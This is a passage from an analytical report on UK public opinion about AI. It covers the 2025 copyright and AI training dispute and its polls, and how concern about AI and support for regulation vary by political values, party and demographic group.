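- Kidron next asked for a ministerial statement and a draft bill on transparency. The Speaker's ruling, in Westminster Brief, was that this did not affect public money, so MPs needed a different objection. They called the statement unnecessary.
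- On 4 June the government offered concessions. It would report on copyright and AI within nine months instead of twelve, and publish a progress statement before then, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Parliamentary ping-pong on DUAB continues*.

The Lords gave way on 11 June. They had defeated the government five times in a row, according to PYMNTS's *UK Data Bill (Finally) Passes* (2025). Opposition came from all sides of the House. In the 2 June debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), a Conservative spokesman supported Kidron, while the government argued that both industries wanted "certainty, not constitutional crises".

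The Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025. It required an economic impact assessment of the consultation's options and a report on transparency, licensing, enforcement and technical ways to control the use of copyrighted work. The Act gave companies no new permission to use such work, so Jackson's description of it as a bill that allowed them to train models on copyrighted material without the owners' knowledge is misleading. Training that infringed copyright before the Act passed still infringed it afterwards, but owners had no new way of finding out about it.

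### What the pollsters asked

Organisations with a stake in the result paid for most of the polls. On 16 December 2024, the day before the consultation opened, a coalition of publishers, newspapers, record labels and authors published figures from YouGov and the campaign group Reset Tech. Meadows (2024) announced the figures on behalf of one coalition member in *Society joins AI Coalition calling on government to protect copyright*. The BPI, the record industry's trade body, released *New survey reveals UK fans want greater transparency over AI generated music* (2025) during the parliamentary dispute. InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results* covers an undated YouGov poll for a large academic publisher.

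The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology industry trade body, replied with *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026). Diffusion also asked a question about copyright in its survey for *UK Compass*.

In the table, a dash means that the sponsor's announcement gives no sample size. Most of the announcements paraphrase the questions.

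| Sponsor | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset Tech, published December 2024 | – | Whether AI companies should have to pay royalties to creators whose work they train on | 72% said yes |
| Reset Tech, published December 2024 | – | Whether they should have to disclose everything they trained their models on | 80% said yes |
| BPI, published April 2025 | More than 1,750 music consumers | AI should not use an artist's music or vocals without permission | 78.5% agreed |
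| BPI, published April 2025 | More than 1,750 music consumers | An AI system should list the music it trained on | 72.7% agreed |
| Cambridge University Press | 2,221 adults | Whether companies should pay for creators' content they have used | 67% said yes, 9% no |
| Diffusion, December 2025 | 2,774 adults after weighting | Permission and payment for creators, or lawful access to keep the UK competitive | 70% chose permission, 17% access |
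| CCIA, published February 2026 | – | Whether the UK should allow AI models to learn from publicly available online content | Supporters led opponents by 14 points |

The rights holders' surveys asked questions that were easy to agree with. Most people think workers deserve payment, and nothing in the announcements suggests that respondents were told of a drawback, such as fewer AI firms in Britain or more expensive AI products. The BPI also surveyed music listeners rather than all adults, and asked whether they agreed with a set of statements. Many accepted some use of AI in music, with 48.6% agreeing that artists should be able to use AI tools if the artist stayed in control.

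Diffusion's question is the best evidence because it gave people an argument for each side. Only 17% chose the view that AI companies needed access to copyrighted material to keep the country competitive, including 3% who strongly preferred it, while 36% strongly preferred the other side. Supporters of the exception might object that "competitive" is abstract. A question that mentioned jobs, or a medical tool that British researchers could not otherwise build, might have increased support for it.

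### Why the technology industry got a different answer

The wording of CCIA's question may explain much of why its result seems to contradict all the others. In its announcement, CCIA refers to AI "learning" from websites, blogs, news articles, forums and images, and does not mention copyright, permission or payment when describing the question. People may not realise that a news article they can read for free is still under copyright. They could also be happy for AI to learn from the article and still think the company should pay the newspaper.

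The 14-point lead does not show how many people were in favour, since it could mean 50% to 36%, or 40% to 26% with a third undecided. Freshwater Strategy (2026), which carried out the poll, also reported that a majority of voters would be concerned if Britain regulated AI more than other countries. CCIA's version of that finding mentions slower innovation and the loss of companies, talent and investment, so respondents may have heard the industry's case in that question but not the creators'.

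Among people who used AI assistants, supporters of letting AI learn from online content led by 37 points. CCIA counted 68% of voters as users. If the two groups are the same, simple arithmetic shows how far non-users must have been on the other side:

(14 − 0.68 × 37) / 0.32 ≈ −35

Opponents therefore led by about 35 points among non-users, a figure the announcement leaves out. CCIA expects support to grow as more people use AI, but here too, users and non-users may differ only because people who like AI are more likely to use it.

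### Nobody seems to have tested the opt-out

None of these questions described the government's actual proposal, which was to give AI companies access to copyrighted work unless creators opted out. A respondent who wanted creators to control their work might have considered an opt-out sufficient or worthless. *UK Compass* reports that fewer than one in five people supported the government's position, but its respondents could only choose between allowing access and requiring permission, with no opt-out option.

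To word the question fairly, pollsters would ask whether companies should have to get permission first or be free to use work unless the owner opts out. They would also mention that some creators might not know they needed to opt out. Support for the opt-out would probably be higher than 17%, but a majority seems very unlikely when so many people want creators to be paid.

### The consultation and the public

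The consultation received 11,520 responses, 1,410 of them by email. The figures below come from the UK Government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025), which the Act required, and cover only people and organisations that used the online form.

| Option | Support |
|---|---|
| Require licences in all cases | 88% |
| Leave the law as it was | 7% |
| Exception with an opt-out (the government's preference) | 3% |
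| Broad exception without an opt-out | 0.5% |
| No preference given | 1.5% |

These figures came from people and organisations that chose to fill in a long form about copyright, but journalists often treated them as a poll. TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* had a headline saying that just 3% of the public agreed with the government. That 3% was about 300 of roughly 10,100 respondents.

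Anyone can reply to a consultation, but people who fear for their income, such as songwriters, have the most reason to. People who would benefit only slightly, by getting a better chatbot, probably won't hear about it. Trade bodies and campaigners also encouraged people to respond, and more than 3,000 replies followed templates they had circulated. The government acknowledged that the result partly reflected the large number of creators who responded. Most respondents from the technology sector preferred one of the two exceptions.

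Having thousands more respondents than YouGov does not make the results more representative of the public, because the extra replies come from the same sort of people. CCIA's *UK AI Ecosystem Poll Shows The Importance Of Copyright And AI Regulation* also reported a one-sided result. It surveyed 500 people who work in or invest in British AI, and 99% said that AI development relied on mining publicly available data. These respondents are well placed to know, but they do not represent the British public.

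A consultation is better suited to finding problems with a proposal than to measuring public opinion. About 80 officials read the replies, without using AI, and could learn why creators thought an opt-out unworkable and why some people in the technology sector thought it too restrictive. The polls suggest that most of the public sided with creators, though by a smaller margin than the consultation's 88% to 3%.

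### What the government has decided since

On 18 March 2026, the government published both documents that the Act required. It said the exception with an opt-out was no longer its preferred way forward, and that it would not change copyright law until it was confident a reform would work for both creators and AI developers. Liz Kendall, then the science secretary, went further, saying the government "no longer has a preferred option", according to Press Gazette's *UK government backs down on plan to water down copyright*.

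Ministers cited both the consultation and weak evidence as reasons. The government admitted it did not know how much AI investment a looser copyright law would bring to Britain, or how an exception would affect the growing licensing market. The accompanying assessment, the UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gave only an illustration of the likely costs and benefits.

The government made few binding commitments on the questions that mattered most to Kidron's supporters. It said it would work with industry on good practice in disclosing training data, monitor how transparency laws worked abroad, and not intervene in the licensing market for now. It also proposed ending copyright protection for works that a computer creates with no human author.

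Some of the follow-up was about other problems. In a statement to UK Parliament, ministers promised a summer consultation on digital replicas, which imitate a real person's face or voice, and more work on labelling AI-generated content. In a poll published by the APPG on music, a cross-party group in Parliament, 83% of UK adults favoured labelling AI-generated songs. Labels would show listeners which songs are AI-generated, but musicians could not use them to find out whether a company had trained on their recordings.

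UK Music, the music industry's umbrella body, welcomed the retreat in *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* but warned that "ruling out bad policy is not the same as establishing a good one". At the end of August 2026, the official page for the UK Government's consultation, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, still said that officials were analysing the feedback. Burnham's government appears not to have announced a decision by early December. In the autumn, its minister for AI relied on existing law, arguing that copyright already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain.

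### Did the fight change views on regulating AI?

The public probably saw copyright mainly as a question of fair payment, and there is little sign that the copyright dispute changed people's wider views of AI. Support for creators was high before the dispute began. Reset Tech's poll came out before the consultation opened, and the BPI cites a 2023 survey across 26 countries in which 76% thought AI should not use an artist's music without authorisation.

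The only British question asked more than once is about "scraping", or extracting content automatically to train AI. YouGov put it to 5,406 adults in Great Britain two months before the consultation, in *Under what circumstances should AI companies be allowed to ‘scrape’ content* (2024), and to 9,816 adults in March 2026. The most common answer got 44% both times, and no answer gained or lost more than four points. Chance alone would rarely produce a four-point change in samples that large, but the change is small after a newspaper campaign, a protest album by more than 1,000 musicians and months of argument in Parliament.

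Worry about AI grew over roughly the same period, but people most often named other harms to the ONS, such as fake news. The fight cannot explain the rise in the share who said laws would make them more comfortable with AI, because those interviews took place in November 2024, which was too early. The fight also did not make AI a political priority. Seven months after the Act passed, hardly anyone named AI as an important issue facing the country.

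People may still connect the subjects. *UK Compass* found that 70% sided with creators, 69% thought that relying on American technology made Britain too dependent on foreign powers, and 68% expected AI mainly to benefit the wealthiest households and corporations. Opinion was more divided when the companies' interests were less central. After reading that sharing anonymised NHS data with private companies could help develop treatments, people opposed it by only 48% to 41%. Resentment of large technology companies would explain much of this pattern. The copyright dispute could have added to that resentment, but no pollster seems to have measured it before and after the dispute.

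Paying creators and testing frontier models have different aims, and neither policy would achieve the other's, even if the same people want both. A developer could license every book it used and still release a dangerous model. Support for paying authors is therefore poor evidence of support for a law on frontier AI, although campaigners for either policy can truthfully say that most of the public wants stricter rules.

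## Which Britons worry most, and does it follow party lines?

Britons with left-wing views worry more about AI than those with right-wing views, but both groups are almost equally keen on laws to control it. The best evidence comes from a British Social Attitudes chapter of July 2025, in which Sippy and colleagues grouped respondents to the Ada Lovelace and Turing institutes' 2024 survey by their political values.

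### Two scales of political values

British Social Attitudes measures values by asking people how far they agree with a series of statements, then averaging their answers. The left-right scale covers economic views, such as whether the government should redistribute income to the less well-off. The libertarian-authoritarian scale covers views on social order, such as whether lawbreakers should get stiffer sentences. Everybody has a position on both scales, so a person can want both redistribution and stiffer sentences.

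Sippy and colleagues compared the third of respondents at one end of each scale with the third at the other, with more than 1,000 people in each group. "Right-wing" therefore means further right than two-thirds of the sample, and the group may include people near the political centre. "Libertarian" on this scale means something like socially liberal. Sippy and colleagues sometimes attribute libertarians' answers to a liking for market competition, but the scale doesn't measure views on markets.

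The table shows each group's average net score (perceived benefit minus concern).

| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing cancer risk | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| General-purpose chatbots | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Assessing loan repayment | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
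| Assessing welfare eligibility | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

People's values affect their opinions of AI most in policing and welfare, where the state uses it to make judgements about individuals. They make almost no difference to opinions of AI in cancer scans. Some of these gaps probably have little to do with AI, since people who want the police to catch more criminals will tend to like any tool that helps.

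Left and right disagree more about the dangers than the benefits. For example, similar shares of the left-wing and right-wing groups thought mental health chatbots were beneficial (36% and 35%), but the left-wing group was more concerned about them (68% to 59%). People on the left were more likely to worry that facial recognition would lead to false accusations (63% to 45%) and that robotic care assistants would cost jobs (62% to 44%). Libertarians were more likely than authoritarians to worry that police facial recognition would discriminate (25% to 9%), but also more likely to think chatbots would save time (62% to 50%).

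Political groups differ only slightly on regulation. The British right is less worried about AI than the left but nearly as willing to accept rules. When the survey asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, 76% of the left-wing group and 70% of the right-wing group chose laws and regulations, as did 77% of libertarians and 67% of authoritarians. Sippy and colleagues had expected more opposition on the right, partly because American research had found that conservatives thought AI risky but opposed government oversight of it.

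These interviews took place in late 2024, so newer figures of this kind would be valuable. On 28 September 2026, NatCen released *Attitudes to... AI*, a podcast billed as a discussion of the latest British Social Attitudes data on AI, but its link for that data leads to the July 2025 chapter.

### Which differences survive statistical controls

A gap between two groups can result from some other difference between them. Older people are less likely to have degrees, for instance, so a difference by age might really be a difference by education. Regression adjusts for this by estimating the gap between people who are alike in the other respects measured.

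After Sippy and colleagues controlled for ethnicity, digital skills, income, age and education, but not gender, people further to the right still had higher net scores for every use of AI except driverless cars. However, political values and the other characteristics together explained only 16% of the variation in scores for police facial recognition and 1% for mental health chatbots.

Support for laws was more strongly related to income and digital skills than to political values. In the model for the answer about laws, people with basic digital skills had about 1.7 times the odds of ticking it as otherwise similar people without them (a coefficient of 0.54). If 60% of people without those skills ticked it, about 72% of otherwise similar people with them would.

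People with higher incomes and basic digital skills were also more positive about most uses of AI, so support for laws does not only reflect worry. They may be hopeful about the technology and want rules that make it usable. People who are comfortable with computers and questionnaires may also select more answers.

### Gender, age, class and ethnicity

The December 2025 survey behind *UK Compass* covers the widest range of groups. The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, paid for the work. Stone, who wrote the full report, says the foundation had no role in the design, analysis or conclusions. But he also thanks two of its staff for their guidance, and on its summary page Diffusion calls the survey a partnership with Minderoo. The funding gives little reason to doubt a gap between men and women, but Diffusion's interpretations, written partly to advise campaigners, need more scrutiny.

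The figures below come from Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI*. A dash means that it gives no figure.

| Group | More excited about AI | More concerned about AI |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 19% | 69% |
| Men | 25% | – |
| Women | 13% | – |
| Aged 18 to 24 | – | 63% |
| Aged 35 to 44 | – | 58% |
| Aged 55 and over | – | 78% |
| University-educated | 25% | 63% |
| Not university-educated | 15% (GCSEs or less) | 72% |
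| Ethnic minorities | 30% | – |
| White British | 17% | – |
| Large urban areas | 30% | – |
| Rural areas | 14% | – |

**Gender.** Women were 10 points more likely than men to be concerned. Among specific risks, the largest gap was over children's safety (65% to 51%), although parents of under-18s were no more worried about this than others. In the Tony Blair Institute's mid-2025 survey, Gilbert and Zandermann found that women were 6% less likely than men to see AI as an opportunity for society, even after controls for age, income, AI use and other factors.

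Diffusion's summary page exaggerates the gap in concern between younger women and men. Diffusion writes there that young women are "20 points more likely to be concerned", next to scores of −41 for women under 50 and −19 for men under 50. These appear to be net scores, the share excited minus the share concerned. Among all adults, there is a similar net gap of 22 points, but women are only 10 points more likely than men to be concerned, and the other 12 points come from their being less excited. The page also lists scores of −7 for men under 50 with degrees and −79 for older women without them, so the differences by sex, age and education do add up, though Diffusion doesn't give the size of either group there.

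**Age.** Older people are not consistently more worried. Gilbert and Zandermann found that 16% of people aged 16 to 24 saw AI mainly as a risk, compared with 41% of those aged 65 to 74. A year later, the Office for National Statistics found no difference by age in the share who thought AI had more risks than benefits, but the questions differed, so the gap may not have closed. Controlling for other factors, Sippy and colleagues found that people over 55 were more positive than young adults about cancer detection and police facial recognition, but more negative about general-purpose chatbots and robotic care assistants.

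Gilbert and Zandermann suggest that the country may become more accepting of AI as today's young optimists grow older. That assumes people will keep their current opinions. Pessimism has grown since their survey, and by April 2026 young people were as likely as the general public to expect AI to eliminate far more jobs than it created.

**Education and class.** Gilbert and Zandermann found that graduates were 5% more likely than otherwise similar people to be positive about AI's effects on society, and that people in white-collar jobs were also more positive. For particular uses of AI, Sippy and colleagues found that a degree was associated with higher scores for driverless cars and robotic care assistants and a lower score for police facial recognition. There was no clear difference for the other five uses.

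There is less evidence on social grade. Diffusion sorted its respondents into six groups by attitude, and two of these groups were about equally concerned about AI despite differing in social grade. In one, 72% were ABC1 (middle class) and 81% were concerned; in the other, the figures were 48% and 83%.

**Income and digital skills.** Income is the most consistent divide in the British Social Attitudes analysis. People with a household income above £1,500 a month, adjusted for household size, had higher net scores for all eight uses after controlling for other factors. The largest difference, 0.35 points, was for welfare assessment, perhaps because people on low incomes are more likely to have a computer assess their own claim. Digital skills mattered most for robotic care assistants (0.45 points), but made no clear difference for welfare assessment or mental health chatbots.

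**Ethnicity.** In Diffusion's survey, which included extra interviews with Black and Asian adults, 80% of people from ethnic minorities had used AI tools, compared with 57% of White British people. Minority respondents were also more likely to trust the government to manage AI (31% to 16%) and slightly less likely to want strong regulation (79% to 86%). Age may explain some of this, since Britain's ethnic minorities are younger on average. But Sippy and colleagues controlled for age and still found that Black and Asian respondents were more positive than others about both kinds of chatbot, though less positive about police facial recognition. Which groups worry most therefore depends on how AI is used.

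### Worry and use are different things

In Diffusion's survey, 31% of people who had used AI tools were excited about the technology, compared with 11% of those who had not. Even among users, excitement was a minority view. The six attitude groups show how far use and worry can diverge:

| Diffusion's name for the group | Share of adults | Have used AI tools | Concerned about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
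| Hopeful Regulators | 13% | 83% | 46% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16% | 82% | 81% |
| Market Optimists | 16% | 81% | 27% |
| Alarmed Populists | 20% | 52% | 97% |
| Uncertain Middle | 11% | 44% | 62% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24% | 31% | 83% |

Diffusion argues that these groups predict people's opinions better than age or class does. This is partly circular, because it defined the groups by people's attitudes to AI, including their level of concern. The table still shows that about a sixth of adults are Pragmatic Sceptics, most of whom use AI but worry about it.

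Party supporters also differ in how much they use AI. City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact* reports that Labour supporters were more likely than those of any other major party to use AI assistants. Two-thirds of all voters had used one, as had 82% of those under 35. Diffusion found that people who had stayed loyal to Labour were less anxious about AI than those leaving the party. Using AI might have reassured the loyalists, but people who still support a government probably also worry less about the issues it handles.

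### What the parties' voters disagree about

The clearest party split is over whether to tax work done by AI. In a YouGov poll in spring 2026, support for such a tax was between 55% and 58% among people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green in 2024. Conservative voters favoured it by 38% to 27%, and Reform UK voters were almost evenly divided, with 34% in favour and 31% against. The split probably reflects people's views on tax as much as their views on AI.

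Diffusion's question about billionaires divided people more. It asked whether they would rather "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires" or support business and engineers to drive growth. These are the results by current voting intention:

| Party | Rein in billionaires | Support business |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 90% | 6% |
| Labour | 62% | 31% |
| Reform UK | 55% | 34% |
| Conservative | 47% | 49% |

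Diffusion calls this the only approach it tested that unites Green and Reform voters. That overstates their agreement, since the two groups are 35 points apart. Its finding that 85% of adults want stronger laws on AI is better evidence of agreement. The full report's wording of the choice also doesn't mention AI, although the summary page presents the result as being about "the US tech billionaires behind AI". The summary page gives Labour's figure as 73%, not 62%, without explaining the difference.

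No published analysis appears to show how British opinion on extinction, or on a ban on superintelligence, divides by party. The closest evidence comes from Diffusion's test of five campaign messages, in which people moved a slider between 0 and 100 as they listened. One message called for the AI Security Institute to have legal powers to test and switch off unsafe systems. Its average score at the end was 72, and was almost the same among Market Optimists and Disengaged Traditionalists, 40% of whom intended to vote Reform. The message wrongly described the institute as an independent regulator, which may have raised the score.

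Another message warned that AI could surpass human intelligence and design bioweapons, and that people might lose the ability to step in. It finished at 66, the lowest of the five messages. Alarmed Populists, who were divided between the Greens and Reform, rated it more highly afterwards, at 77. Interest in catastrophic risk therefore doesn't seem limited to one side of politics. But these scores measure the appeal of an unopposed speech, and the message did not mention extinction.

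Ratings of a message about innovation and growth followed a more familiar pattern, averaging 71.5 among Conservative voters, 69.1 among Labour voters and 59.3 among Green voters.

Figures for each party's voters are especially uncertain because the groups are small. Of the 1,427 people in Verian (2026), a poll about AI, roughly 114 had voted Reform in 2024 and 71 had voted Green. YouGov (2025) advises against using figures from groups of fewer than 100. YouGov's own samples are often larger, but YouGov (2026), a poll of 2,121 adults on other subjects, included only 256 people who had voted Reform in 2024. If the tax poll was of similar size, the gap of at least 21 points between Labour and Reform voters is real, but the four-point gap between Conservative and Reform voters could be chance.

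Results by party also depend on how the pollster defines a party's voters. The same 2026 poll included 404 people who intended to vote Reform, far more than had voted for it in 2024. YouGov reported the tax question by past vote and Diffusion reported the billionaires question by current intention, so "Reform voters" are different groups in the two results.

### The marginal-seats survey

Diffusion's survey included 400 extra interviews in marginal constituencies, defined as seats won by less than three points in 2024. Voters there were more likely than voters elsewhere to support Reform (34% against 25%) and less likely to support the Greens (15% against 20%). They were also more protective on several AI questions, by 11 points on children's use of AI, 8 on dependence on American technology and 3 on government oversight.

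The last of these gaps could easily be due to chance, because a gap of less than about six points on oversight means little after weighting. So the finding that matters for a law on AI is that marginal seats look much like the rest of the country.

Diffusion makes a bolder claim, that "AI anxiety is reshaping the electoral map". Its main evidence is that people leaving Labour were more worried about AI than those staying. But voters who have lost faith in a government may be gloomier about many things, and few of Diffusion's respondents named AI as a priority. The survey also probably exaggerates Labour's losses, because 33% of respondents recalled voting Labour in 2024, compared with 19% of adults in Verian's weighting target, which is based on the election results and population estimates.

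Stone argues that trust decides where worried voters go, to the Greens if they think the state can still act and to Reform if they don't. His figures do not fit this argument well. Only 3% of Alarmed Populists trusted the government to control AI, yet slightly more of them favoured the Greens (28%) than Reform (25%). Reform's support rose most in Scotland, by 21 points, where 51% of people had no trust at all in the government on AI. It rose by only 11 points in the East Midlands, where more people (64%) had no trust at all.

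### Will AI become a partisan issue?

AI is not yet a partisan issue in Britain, although a few AI policies are. Large majorities on the left and right say laws would make them more comfortable with AI, and voters who worry about it are moving to parties at opposite ends of the political spectrum. Politicians have not given voters clear sides to choose between, because Conservative and Labour governments have both backed the AI Security Institute and put off a law on frontier AI.

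The strongest reason to expect a split comes from the United States, where liberals have become much more worried since 2023 that AI will end humanity, while conservatives have not. Many voters have no firm opinion on AI policy and may adopt their party's position once it has one. Elon Musk could speed this up, since 44% of Reform voters have a favourable view of him and only 3% of Green voters do.

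An experiment in Diffusion's survey shows how such a division might start. The survey randomly split its sample into thirds and asked each third a different version of a question about how important it was for the UK to develop its own AI. Two of the versions named a rival country. The table shows the share who answered "extremely" or "very" important, by current voting intention.

| Wording | Green | Reform UK |
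|---|---|---|
| No rival named | 37% | 53% |
| "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" | 57% | 57% |
| "before China does" | 34% | 69% |

Two parties could therefore support the same investment in British AI but campaign against each other over the reason for it. Diffusion's warning that naming the wrong country backfires is too strong. It is based partly on an eight-point fall among 2024 Green voters, only about 55 of whom can have seen each version.

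The main reason to doubt that parties will split over AI is that they have little to gain from it. Few voters treat AI as a priority, and a party that opposed safety rules would disagree with most of its own supporters. Left and right can also support the same rules for different reasons, such as protecting workers or national security. Sippy and colleagues still expect technology regulation to become more politically contentious, as it has in America.

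Some parts of AI policy may become party issues. Parties already disagree about tax, welfare and policing, and voters' answers on AI follow those divisions. A government that taxed companies for replacing workers with AI, or let software decide benefit claims, would probably start a party argument much sooner than one that required safety tests for frontier models.
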